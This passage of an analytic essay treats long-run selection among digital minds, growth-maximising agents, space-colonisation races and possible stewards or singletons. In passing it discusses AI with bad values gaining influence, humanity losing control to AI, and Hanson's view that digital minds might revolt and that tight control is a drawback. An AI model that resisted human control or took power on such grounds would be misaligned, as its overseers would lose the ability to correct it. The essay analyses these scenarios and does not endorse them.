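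Assadi credits Shulman with the first version of this argument, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Christiano concludes that selection favours patience, not selfishness. Patient investors earn higher returns than impatient ones and eventually own most of the wealth. He thinks people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic. He expects a world built on a mixture of those wishes to be, by his own standards, perhaps ten times worse than one built on his values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

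Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states the idea more exactly. It assumes that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning power they could later use for any purpose. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a sure way to win games like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and use the same method. Both would then win, which is impossible. The proof depends on the two players having the same options, and critics of strategy-stealing doubt that actors with good values have the same options as actors with bad ones.

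Uploads who did their own work would find the waiting hard, because they would have to live like growth-maximisers for years. Carlsmith points out that people don't have to do the work that serves their values themselves. Parents who fight badly can hire a guard to protect their children, and people could similarly have AI systems compete for them. This would also make leisure much cheaper. In the two-type example, every new copy wants leisure, so the cost rises with the population. If AI managed the investments instead, a fixed number of people could keep spending a fifth of their original income. Their fortune would end up about a fifth smaller than that of a growth-maximiser who started with the same amount, and it would fall no further behind.

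### When could the savers stop?

Savers who want to spend more than that have to wait until their rivals can no longer grow, or they will lose ground. Shulman argues that growth has a natural end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach and a civilization can only settle a limited region. It could send out self-copying probes as fast as possible, then turn to creating good lives once there was nothing left to claim. The instructions for creating those lives might take up a billionth of a probe's memory and slow it by a trillionth, which would put it a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years.

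How much a slower civilization loses depends on the size of this gap. Suppose two civilizations start 10 light-years apart and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If one travels 1 percent slower, its rival will surround it and leave it a ball of space about 500 light-years in radius, a tiny part of our galaxy. If it is slower by only a trillionth, the two will split the reachable universe almost equally. Savers can therefore carry their instructions with them and lose little, as long as they don't travel noticeably slower than anyone else.

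Hanson agreed that colonists could succeed this way if they first competed as aggressively as the rest, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

### The cost of keeping one's values

The savers' successors also have to keep valuing what the saving was for. Suppose that one saver in a hundred comes to value growth for its own sake each month, and nobody changes back. Half of the savers would become growth-maximisers in less than six years, even if nobody outgrew them.

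Drift in the other direction does growth-maximisers less harm. If some of their descendants start taking leisure, those descendants multiply more slowly and become a smaller share of the population. But a saver who forgets the purpose of saving continues to grow at full speed, so competition doesn't correct the mistake, and savers have to find and fix it themselves. If doing so slowed their growth by even 2 percent, the growth-maximisers in the two-type example would still become the majority in about 40 years.

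The disadvantage might be much smaller. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an upload who is about to change herself gives a trusted copy the power to reverse the change if it turns her into someone she would not have wanted to become. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, and that people might be able to reset a system whose goals had drifted. These methods should work well for a probe that only has to preserve its instructions, but they would be less reliable for a mind that must keep redesigning itself to stay competitive, because it may not be able to tell what a much cleverer successor will want. A rival that doesn't mind what its successors want, as long as they are powerful, can try new designs more freely. A commenter on *Why might the future be good?* suspected that minds with stable values would be too inefficient to survive such competition, even if one could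 survive as a singleton.

Replying to Christiano's 2019 post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its owner may have to respect the owner's mistakes, and that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that the owner could ask the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep the owner in control of it, leaving the methods to the AI instead of giving detailed orders such as "start a car company". He was more worried that people would hand their resources to an AI with bad values because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He also thought an AI with long-term goals might gain a one-time advantage, since most people care more about the next few years than about the distant future. Dai objected that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the future's potential value.

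### Races that nobody wants, and rivals that want to race

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes colonists who send small craft to other stars, build colonies there and launch more craft from them. If nobody can enforce property rights in places no one has reached, the colonists with the highest average speed will stay at the frontier. Colonists might burn most of what they find to get to the next star slightly sooner.

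Carlsmith thinks discussions of competition often confuse two kinds of contest. In an arms race, both sides would prefer fewer weapons, so a reliable agreement would benefit both. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would agree to slow down a race through space, because it would want some matter left to make into paperclips. In the other kind of contest, one competitor is a growth-maximiser, which wants to use up resources as fast as possible and has no further purpose for them, so it would have no reason to agree to slow down.

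Suppose two civilizations are settling the same region, with numbers invented for illustration. Going slowly uses up a tenth of the territory they reach, while hurrying uses up four-tenths. Hurrying also lets them reach 2 percent more territory in total before the rest drifts out of range. If only one hurries, it gets 95 percent of the territory.

| | Territory reached | Left to use |
|---|---|---|
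| Each, if both go slowly | 50 | 45 |
| Each, if both hurry | 51 | 31 |
| The one that hurries alone | 97 | 58 |
| The one that goes slowly alone | 5 | 5 |

Two civilizations that want something left to use will both hurry if they can't trust each other, although both would be better off going slowly. A civilization that cares only about how much territory it reaches prefers to race, because it gets 51 units in a race and 50 in a truce. It might still agree to go slowly in exchange for 55 units, which would leave its rival with about 40 to use instead of 31. Carlsmith's growth-maximisers would refuse even this deal, because they want speed itself.

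At first, the fastest colonists might hurry only because they fear losing. But if some of them enjoy the race, or care about nothing else, Hanson's selection effect will keep them at the frontier while anyone tempted to stop falls behind. An agreement to slow down would therefore be much easier to reach early, before the frontier is left to colonists who want to race. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, similarly argues that the colonists' character will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

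### Other advantages that rivals might have

People with good values may be unwilling to copy everything that works. Carlsmith notes that a rival might lie and steal when they would refuse to. The most effective methods might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and people who adopted them would destroy what they were competing to protect. Millidge takes comfort from the success of liberal societies, but Carlsmith thinks a century or so of evidence covers very few of the political systems that might exist.

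Some disadvantages have nothing to do with scruples. People may have to protect fragile biological bodies, and bad values may be easier to spread by persuasion than good ones. A rival could also gain by not stopping to reflect, even if reflection would leave it horrified by its own methods. One of Carlsmith's readers worried about a rush to launch space probes, in which those who wanted to reflect first would lose to those who didn't.

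Carlsmith concedes that he chose the rivals that would do best against good values. Real competition might never produce them, and a real rival might have moral rules or vulnerable dependants of its own. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. These points make most of his examples less worrying. Growth-maximisers are an exception because selection would reward any step towards valuing growth for its own sake, so it could produce them even if nobody set out to.

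### Would a world of growth-maximisers be worthless?

Carlsmith came to regret calling these agents "locusts", because the word makes them sound like pests. To keep winning, they would have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and become as intelligent as they could, so learning and discovery would continue. They might also be conscious, if consciousness comes with the self-modelling that a capable agent needs.

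Carlsmith is less hopeful about other things people value. Pleasure might survive if it is closely tied to getting what one wants, but he finds this harder to believe. Some people see beauty in anything well suited to its purpose, such as a gazelle, but he does not find missiles especially beautiful, though they suit their purpose too. Growth-maximisers might cooperate when it benefited them, but they would probably not be kind to the weak, and they would still fight wars. Their world might at least be varied, with strategies constantly changing as rivals adapted. He compares it to wild nature, which some people admire and others find appalling.

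Carlsmith worries that two things found together tend to separate when agents pursue only one of them. Happiness and power may go together today, but an agent that cares only about power will drop happiness as soon as something else gets it more power. He doesn't claim to know how such a world would turn out, but he thinks it is likely enough to be terrible that people should not simply let it happen. Variety and intelligence alone are not much comfort, because Bostrom's uninhabited society could have plenty of both.

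### What a free market would leave unprotected

People who value leisure and conscious experience can spend their own money on them. Governments don't normally tax investment to make sure that people consume enough, and Bostrom asks why they should make an exception for eudaemonic agents, his term for conscious agents who spend part of their resources on things worth having for their own sake.

People who value more than growth could fall behind partly because their property may not be secure. Growth-maximisers could seize it in a coup or a series of small raids, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. People who value more than growth could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gained because they would be less productive. Even perfectly secure property rights would protect only what they already own. More efficient rivals would still reach the unclaimed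 parts of the universe first, so the share held by people who value more than growth would shrink.

But eudaemonic agents could have a smaller share of the world's resources and still have more than before. Bostrom notes that non-eudaemonic agents could be useful if they made the total larger. If their work multiplied the world's resources by 20 while the eudaemonic share fell from 100 percent to 10 percent, eudaemonic agents would have twice as much as before. Eudaemonic agents would be worse off only if their rivals took more from them, or from what they could otherwise have obtained, than those rivals added.

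Even secure owners can change their minds, or have successors who want something else. Bostrom points out that if some eudaemonic agents become growth-maximisers, at least as many growth-maximisers must become eudaemonic to keep the eudaemonic population from shrinking. A market has no particular tendency to make this happen.

Bostrom's remaining reason is that a future with eudaemonic agents is a public good, because people can enjoy the thought of it whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a million people would each give $1,000 to be certain of such a future, and securing it would cost them $100 each. They would all gain from a joint fund. But if each contribution raises the chance of success by only one in a million, it is worth a tenth of a cent to the person who makes it. So each person keeps the $100, and they don't get the future they all wanted. The problem would be smaller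 if patient savers came to own most of the wealth, as Christiano expects, because a lineage with a tenth of the world's resources could make a large difference by itself.

Bostrom thinks that if the competition turned into war, some eudaemonic agents might survive by choosing the right allies. Eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents might fight on the same side, and mind-scanning might let allies prove that they would never change sides. Eudaemonic members of the winning alliance could then be permanently safe. But many others might die first, and the alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

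### Three ways to escape competition

According to Assadi, three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of them.

No state has ever ruled the whole world, though the largest political units have grown over time. States might gradually hand over power to a world government, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. Assadi suggests that a similar leap could raise a country's share from 15 percent to 95 percent, although several countries might grow at once and preserve the balance of power. A world government would also have to last, because if it collapsed after a million years,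 competition could still shape nearly all of the time that remained.

Independent parties can sometimes cooperate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Rival powers would find it harder to trust each other, but they might deposit large sums that they would forfeit by breaking a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it.

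A programming contest in 2015 showed how such a robot could go wrong. Competitors wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads that had to look correct to expert judges but secretly give false results. The winning program could count an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

Strong defences would make agreement unnecessary, because a group could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands, where foragers kept their way of life because the farmers who displaced foragers on the mainland could not yet cross the ocean. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another.

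### Would defence beat attack in space?

Long before then, distance might protect whoever arrives first. An attacker would have to send forces across many light-years, while the defender could prepare in place, perhaps using only a small part of its resources. But the most efficient large structures in space might be too big to dodge attacks, and an attacker might also be able to make stars explode. Carlsmith is unsure which side would have the advantage and is surprised by how confident other people are. If attack is easier, peaceful civilizations would have to devote a lot of resources to weapons, and they could not negotiate an end to the arms race with rivals that enjoy building weapons.

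One of his readers put the chance that defence would win at about 80 percent, and estimated that doing nothing about growth-maximisers would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. The second estimate seems to assume that people lose everything if attack wins and nothing if defence does. But strong defences would also protect whatever growth-maximisers had already claimed. If they controlled half of all resources when defence became decisive, the expected loss would be 60 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If they controlled only a thousandth, it would be barely more than 20 percent. Secure borders are therefore worth much more if they are established before selection gives growth-maximisers a large share of resources.

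The same reader thought there was a roughly 40 percent chance that advanced agents could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. Growth-maximisers would gain no resources from this, but anyone who wanted destruction for its own sake could cause it, however well their neighbours defended themselves.

### How likely is it that all three will be missing?

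Assadi's model turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of these)

Assadi doesn't estimate these probabilities, so the figures below are only illustrations.

| No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No strong defence, given both | Lower bound |
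|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 50% | 21% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% | 7.2% |

Assadi argues that people can dismiss the possibility only if they are very confident about at least one of the conditions. But the second row shows that fairly high confidence in all three is enough to push the bound below 1 percent. The chances must take account of what has already failed, though. If mistrust had prevented a world government, it would probably make treaties harder too, and the third row allows for this.

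A low bound doesn't guarantee a low risk, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Suppose the person in the first row gives this a one-in-four chance, and thinks nothing else would then prevent an evolutionary future. That adds 10 percentage points (40% × 25%), for a total of 31 percent. A 10 percent chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first would reduce the total to about 28 percent.

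## What could a steward do about selection, and at what cost?

Even a world government could let competition decide the future if it chose the wrong measures. Bostrom thinks a steward could either keep growth-maximisers from appearing or change the environment so that they no longer had the highest fitness. He denies that the second option would mean propping up the unfit, because laws, taxes and customs already affect which types do well. A steward would not have to restrain agents that cared only about work unless they threatened to reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic agents.

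### Screening and bans

Screening out new types would not reduce the growth advantage of those that got through. If a steward examined everyone who wanted to upload and turned away 99 of every 100 growth-maximisers, their starting share in the two-type example would fall from one in a thousand to one in 100,000, but they would still reach half the population after about 83 months instead of 50. People who passed the examination might also change later, through learning, enhancement or an unlucky combination of mental modules. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove those who already want to multiply. He would reserve screening for cases where the harm is clear and prevention requires little sacrifice, such as a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

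Banning a type would reduce its fitness to zero wherever the steward could enforce the ban. Bostrom considers a ban on outsourcing simple but crude, because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. The ban would apply to an upload that hired a module to do its accounts as well as to one that had outsourced its whole mind.

Enforcement would also be difficult, since one hidden copy on a private computer could restart a lineage. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a mind. It suggests a digital inspector that would have full access to a computer, report any crime and discard its memories of everything else. The inspector's code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. But the paper notes that cryptography might make some things easier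 to hide.

### A tax that makes growth rates equal

Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. People would still outsource the tasks where it helps most, and the steward could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive.

The two-type example shows how high that might be. Growth-maximisers invest all their income in copying, and leisure-takers invest 80 percent. Suppose that everyone has the same income and that growth-maximisers make up a share p of the population. The steward taxes their income at a rate T and gives the money to the leisure-takers, who must spend it on copies. As fractions of the untaxed growth-maximisers' rate, the two types now grow at these rates:

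growth-maximisers = 1 − T

leisure-takers = 0.8 + T × p/(1 − p)

The last term is the subsidy, because p/(1 − p) growth-maximisers pay for each leisure-taker. The two rates are equal when

T = 0.2 × (1 − p)

If growth-maximisers are half the population, the tax is 10 percent. Both types then grow at 90 percent of the untaxed growth-maximisers' rate, and their shares stop changing. A higher tax would shrink the growth-maximisers' share.

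Growth-maximisers could evade the tax by pretending to take leisure. A successful pretender would pay no tax and collect the subsidy, so it would outgrow real leisure-takers whenever pretending cost less than the fifth of its income that real leisure costs. If pretending cost 5 percent, the steward would have to find and shut down about one pretender in ten every month to cancel the advantage. Harsher penalties might not help, because inspectors also punish some honest agents by mistake. In one example from Lo and Zhao's model, real compliance did best only when the penalty removed between about 12 and 56 percent of an offender's offspring.

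Even without fraud, selection would favour whatever design gave up the least to qualify for the subsidy. If the law counted an hour of quiet music as leisure, uploads that didn't enjoy music but could work while it played would do very well. A steward would have to keep revising the definition of leisure, and it might not be able to tell whether anyone was enjoying themselves.

### Quotas and endowments

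Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would then probably limit how fast people could reproduce, so similar limits on digital minds need not be unfair. A government could issue a fixed number of permits, or require parents to put up enough money to meet a child's needs before creating it.

Under an equal quota, leisure-takers would reproduce as fast as growth-maximisers, provided that they could afford their full allowance. In the two-type example, a limit of 0.8 doublings a month would achieve this. But growth-maximisers would have a fifth of their income left over, and would look for other ways to expand. They could buy other people's permits, run one enormous mind instead of a million ordinary ones, or pay for a campaign to abolish the quota. The steward would therefore have to forbid the sale of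 permits and limit each lineage's hardware as well as its copies.

People could also win elections by copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Under that rule, growth-maximisers who began with one vote in a thousand would still have that share after a hundred doublings, and could not repeal the tax merely by multiplying. The rule would protect the measures that slow their growth, though it would not slow growth itself.

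The endowment rule would help the copies more than the leisure-takers. It would stop Hanson's contract lawyer from copying herself on credit, but it would only delay the growth-maximisers. If the money had to lie idle and made each copy ten times as expensive, both types would multiply at a tenth of their former speed, and growth-maximisers would reach half the population after 500 months instead of 50. If copies could invest their endowments, the delay would be much shorter, because the clan's wealth would keep compounding.

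An endowment based on need would also favour uploads that could live on almost nothing, because they would be the cheapest to create. A flat sum would avoid this, but clans might still evade the rule by choosing copies that would hand the money back.

### Reserves and overseers

A steward could instead set aside resources that growth-maximisers are not allowed to use. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 percent of resources to digital minds that are extremely efficient at turning resources into well-being, and 0.01 percent to humans. Someone who cared only about total well-being would find this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds would make the economy much larger. After a little more than 13 doublings, 0.01 percent of the economy would be as large as the whole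 economy is today.

A reserve changes fitness only inside its borders, where eudaemonic agents no longer have to outgrow outsiders. Growth-maximisers could still arise among its residents, so it would need its own rules on copying. It would also need protection from much more powerful neighbours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and to design successors that want the same. Selection would act on these guardians too, since those that devoted fewer resources to protecting the reserve could make more copies of themselves.

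The trusted overseers in Bostrom's safety pacts would reduce the number of people who become growth-maximisers by accident. In the earlier example, one saver in a hundred came to value growth each month, and half had changed after about six years. If overseers reversed nine of every ten changes, it would take about 58 years for half to change. But a pact would not restrain anyone who already wanted to multiply, and someone who hoped to become a growth-maximiser could choose a lenient overseer. A long series of small changes might also escape notice unless the overseer compared each new version with the original, and an overseer who did so might block changes that the person had good reason to want.

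### Does it take a singleton?

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control selection. Suppose a steward governs one country, where growth-maximisers are half the population and pay the 10 percent tax. A rival country has no tax, consists entirely of growth-maximisers and starts with a thousandth of the first country's population. The rival doubles every month, while the taxed country grows at 90 percent of that rate, so their populations are equal after about 100 months. After another 100, the rival is a thousand times larger. The steward has stopped selection between its citizens but not between countries. Bostrom adds that governments might foresee this and cut back on leisure long before a rival caught up.

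How fast this process runs depends on how much the protection costs. If a country of growth-maximisers spent 0.01 percent of its income on a reserve and invested the rest, the same rival would need more than 8,000 years to catch up. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger against plans to keep most of the population eudaemonic than against plans to keep a small part of it that way.

If defence is much easier than attack, the smaller, taxed country can keep its territory and its holidays from the larger one, however far it falls behind. It would still lose the competition for unclaimed resources. A local steward might therefore protect part of the future without a singleton, but probably not most of it.

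If a treaty made every country levy the tax, none would gain on the others. In the tax example, a country that secretly dropped the tax would not grow faster at once, because its leisure-takers would lose their subsidy. Its growth would speed up only as growth-maximisers became a larger share of its population. After six months it would be about 9 percent larger than if it had complied, and after a year 37 percent larger. Inspectors would therefore have some time to notice, but after two years the country would be 2.7 times as large as if it had complied.

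Assadi thinks it may be more promising to promote agreements between countries than a world government. One possible model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it finds to be seeking nuclear weapons. A treaty on copying could similarly offer advanced chips to countries that accepted inspection. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to make reliable agreements easily, by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because systems built like today's might understand their own code no better than people understand their brains. A treaty strong enough to control selection everywhere would hardly refute Bostrom anyway, because he counts a stable alliance as a singleton.

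### Would a singleton hold together?

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) objects that no mind or political system is ever fully unified, and that internal conflict would push a supposed singleton towards whatever worked in practice, regardless of its values. This is a serious problem for a world with a single will, but Bostrom's singleton needs only some way to settle internal disputes and enforce a few basic laws. It could leave most people's lives alone.

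But selection could also act on the steward's own parts. If it ran as many copies or departments, the ones best at getting larger budgets would grow, whether or not they were best at their jobs. A steward would have to apply its measures against selection to itself as well as to its citizens.

Distance would make this harder. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give every space colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, with stricter checks as technology improved. If the checks did not improve, and each generation of colonists had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the desire, a line of descent would probably lose it within about 700 generations. If the chance halved every generation, the total risk for one line would never reach one in 500. But if the number of colonies also doubled every generation, the expected number of failures per generation would stay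 the same, so the checks must improve faster than the colonies multiply. Bostrom notes that a singleton could delay large-scale settlement until it had the necessary technology.

### What control would cost

In the tax example, protecting leisure-takers makes the civilization much smaller. If growth-maximisers were half the population when the tax began and room were unlimited, the population after 100 months would be about a five-hundredth of what it would have been without the tax. If resources are limited and no rival takes them first, the slower civilization will eventually fill the same space, so the loss is mostly a delay. Some of the lost output is also given up in exchange for leisure, which the tax is meant to protect.

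Permanent oppression would be much worse. Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi cites Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state could last longer than any before it, because its rulers would have no outside world to compare themselves with and could stagnate without falling behind. They might prefer stagnation, since avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime. Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) points out that a singleton has no checks and balances, which makes its values extremely important. An aligned steward would presumably not want to oppress anyone, but somebody else might seize the systems it had built to inspect every computer and license every copy.

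A well-meaning steward could also decay. Hanson suspects that a world government would "rot", as ageing bodies, old software, legal systems and firms tend to, because no competitor would replace it when it began to work badly. An AI steward differs from these examples in that it could restore itself from a saved state, though that state might be badly out of date if society had changed.

A steward might also favour the wrong type. Assadi notes that humanity could choose its future only if it knew a great deal about the long-run effects of its choices, and he leaves open whether anyone could know enough. A steward that wrongly judged a group of hard-working uploads to be unconscious might tax or ban a population that was living well. Selection also leads to mistakes, but rivals can abandon a failed practice one at a time, whereas a singleton might impose the same mistake on everyone.

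### Would values drift instead?

Hanson thinks weak selection is a danger in itself. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that people find it hard to change their norms and ideas of status while their associates keep the old ones, so these improve mainly through competition between whole cultures. The world now has less cultural variety than it did a few centuries ago, and much weaker selection between cultures. Norms keep changing, but little removes the harmful changes. Hanson calls this cultural drift, blames it for falling birth rates, and expects a shrinking population to nearly halt innovation.

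Digital minds might escape cultural drift, because wages near subsistence would expose them to strong selection. But if humans kept them under tight control, they could not form their own cultures. Hanson expects that both they and humans would then keep drifting, at least until the digital minds revolted. He considers this a neglected drawback of AI safety efforts.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* sets out the reasoning step by step, but its author is confused about why the drift is a problem. Hanson uses "drift" to mean that cultures are moving away from what helps them survive and spread. A society with no rivals could tolerate a good deal of drift, but it would still be in trouble if it stopped repairing its power stations. Millidge gives Hanson some support by arguing that drift seldom produces anything people value.

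A steward could reply that its measures need not end selection. The tax cancels only the reproductive disadvantage of taking leisure. Among people who take leisure, those who did better work in their remaining time or belonged to better-run communities would still leave more copies. A strict equal quota would remove much of that advantage, so Hanson's argument is stronger against quotas than against taxes.

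The steward could also protect variety by letting many communities live by different rules, allowing people to move between them and publishing how each was doing. Communities with bad customs would then lose members without anyone starving. Communities would still compete to attract people, which might favour advertising over good government, but the steward could watch for that. Bostrom's singleton could permit such experiments because it would keep the power to step in later.

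Hanson says only that harmful drift is plausible. Low birth rates are real but may have causes other than drift, and digital minds could multiply without any change in human family life. His argument gives a steward good reason to leave room for cultures to succeed and fail, but only weak reason to let growth-maximisers take over.

### Acting early or late

The tax example also shows how much timing matters. In the table, growth-maximisers begin as one in a thousand, and the steward introduces the tax at different times, always at the rate that holds shares constant from then on. The last column gives the time an untaxed country of growth-maximisers would need to catch up if it had a thousandth of the population when the tax began.

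| Month the tax begins | Growth-maximisers' share from then on | Tax rate | Growth compared with the rival's | Time until the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 80% | 50 months |
| 25 | 3% | 19% | 81% | 51 months |
| 50 | 51% | 10% | 90% | about 100 months |
| 75 | 97% | 0.6% | 99.4% | about 140 years |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.02% | 99.98% | over 4,000 years |

An early tax preserves a population that grows slowly because nearly everyone takes leisure. By month 75, a tax of less than 1 percent is enough and rivals pose little threat, but only 3 percent of the population is left to benefit. A steward that wants to protect most people has to act within about four years, before growth-maximisers become the majority, and has to deal with outside rivals by then.

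The people the steward serves would change over the same period. Assadi points out that competition can alter what the dominant actors value, so if they later get to choose the future, they will choose according to values that competition has shaped. If the steward put the tax to a vote of all uploads in month 10, the voters would overwhelmingly be people who liked leisure. In month 60, growth-maximisers would outnumber leisure-takers by about four to one.

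Bostrom and Shulman give another reason to build stable institutions early. If digital societies had wars and revolutions as often as human ones, but measured in their own faster time, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. For example, if uploads ran a thousand times faster than people and had one revolution per century of their own experience, a revolution would happen about every five weeks of human time.

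But a steward that acts early would have little evidence to go on. After two years, growth-maximisers would still be only about 3 percent of the population, and nobody could be sure that their descendants would keep their values or that leisure slowed growth. The steward could begin with measures that need few resources and are easy to undo, such as a register of copies, shared votes and a small reserve. It could also save copies of willing uploads from the early population and restart them if the tax came too late. They could then resume their lives, but they would not recover the resources that others had used in the meantime.

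A steward would lose little by waiting to act on selection among biological people. In the earlier example of selection through family size, the growth-maximisers' share would rise from 0.1 percent to less than 0.2 percent over a century. Parents who chose ambitious children could change the population much faster, but still only once a generation.

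## If selection changes what descendants want, whose wishes count?

A steward that did whatever most people wanted could get opposite instructions from two votes held two months apart. Suppose, in the two-type upload example, leisure-takers always vote to protect leisure and growth-maximisers always vote against it. At the start, 99.9 percent of uploads favour protection. About half do after 50 months, and 0.1 percent do after 100. The measure would pass with 53 percent of the vote in month 49 and fail with 46 percent in month 51, without anyone changing their mind.

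A population's wishes can change because people change their minds or because other people outnumber them. Take 1,000 uploads, 600 of whom want to protect leisure. If 100 supporters change their minds, support falls to 50 percent. It also falls to 50 percent if everyone keeps their opinion and the 400 opponents multiply to 600. If the opponents multiply to 600 and 60 supporters also change sides, support falls to 45 percent. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects:

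change in support = Cov(w, s)/w̄ + E(w × Δs)/w̄

Here s is 1 for a supporter and 0 for an opponent, w is the number of successors an upload leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Δs is the difference between an upload's opinion and its successors' opinions. Cov is the covariance, which is negative when opponents leave more successors than supporters, and E is the average over all uploads. In the last case, the first term is a loss of 10 percentage points because opponents left more successors, and the second is a loss of 5 points because successors changed their minds. An opinion poll would show only the total loss, but a steward with a register of copies could calculate both parts.

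A shift in values seems to deserve more respect when people change their minds than when one group outnumbers another, because people may have good reasons for changing their minds. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that moral change is progress when it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. Outnumbering another group involves none of these. But people also change their minds for bad reasons. Bostrom and Shulman worry that employers might press workers to alter their own motives, and that the altered workers would no longer want to undo the change.

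Democracies already accept that the balance of opinion shifts as older voters die and younger ones replace them. But anyone who copies an upload knows roughly how the copy will vote, which parents cannot be sure of when they have a baby who will vote 18 years later. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

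### Should people accept that values will change?

Hanson thinks people who fear their descendants' values are objecting to a kind of change that has always happened. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several conversations in which Hanson defends this view. Attitudes to family, work, religion and authority have changed so much that many of our ancestors would dislike ours. Hanson thinks argument caused little of this change, because people mostly go along with their world as it changes. He sees no reason why our descendants should not choose what to become, as we do. He compares controlling them to deciding in 1960 what all future computers could be like.

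Hanson also asked the AI researcher Katja Grace what she wanted to preserve. Someone might accept losing a favourite song if people still liked the genre, losing the genre if they still liked music, and losing music if they enjoyed some other complex and skilful art. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that people have reason to preserve whatever they value. This seems right, and it doesn't require a sharp boundary. A person can be relaxed about losing hip hop and alarmed about losing all enjoyment without knowing exactly where between the two they should start to worry.

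Hanson suspects that some of the fear of AIs is favoritism towards one's own kind. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Hanson denies that AIs are more likely than future humans to turn violent or to have values that would make the future worthless. This is partly a prediction, and selection could prove it wrong about both groups.

Even without a controlling steward, descendants under strong selection would not get to choose their future, because growth-maximisers would become the majority whatever the other uploads decided. Bostrom and Shulman write that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing electorates with whatever reproduces best in the very short run. Respect for descendants' choices is therefore a reason to protect them from selection as well as from a controlling steward. A reply to Hanson on *Robin Hanson and I talk about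 AI risk* adds that people should try to understand changes in values before allowing large ones, since they may later lose the option of preventing them. The reply accepts that such caution could permanently stifle the future, but argues that the question deserves more than ten years out of a billion.

Some people may also feel that the winners of a competition deserve what they win. Bostrom answers that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be good. *Disentangling our terminal and instrumental values* quotes Hanson's description of a more sophisticated version of this view, in which a person might see herself as mainly a product of natural selection and reject as a random error anything about her that won't help her descendants to be selected. Hanson presents this as one of two extremes. The other is to endorse every accident that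 shaped her. The first extreme confuses the cause of a value with its object. Parents may love their children because such love once helped genes to spread, but the object of their love is still the children.

### How could a steward weigh conflicting wishes?

The simplest rule is to give every living mind one vote, so that nobody has to obey laws they have no say in. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's, who lives under human laws but cannot vote, own property or choose to sign a contract. Growth-maximisers without a vote would have the same complaint. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that equal votes would give fast-copying minds control over welfare payments and property law, on which everyone else might depend. The number of voters may also be unclear, since an upload could split into copies the day before an election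 and merge the day after. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, ask how many votes a person should have if that person can split into identical copies and merge again.

Making copies share their founder's vote, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, would remove this incentive. Growth-maximisers would together keep one vote in a thousand, but after 100 months each copy would have about a millionth of a leisure-taker's voting power. If the copies ran a thousand times faster than people, they would also have had more than 8,000 years of experience since their founders uploaded. By then it would be odd to treat a whole lineage as one voter.

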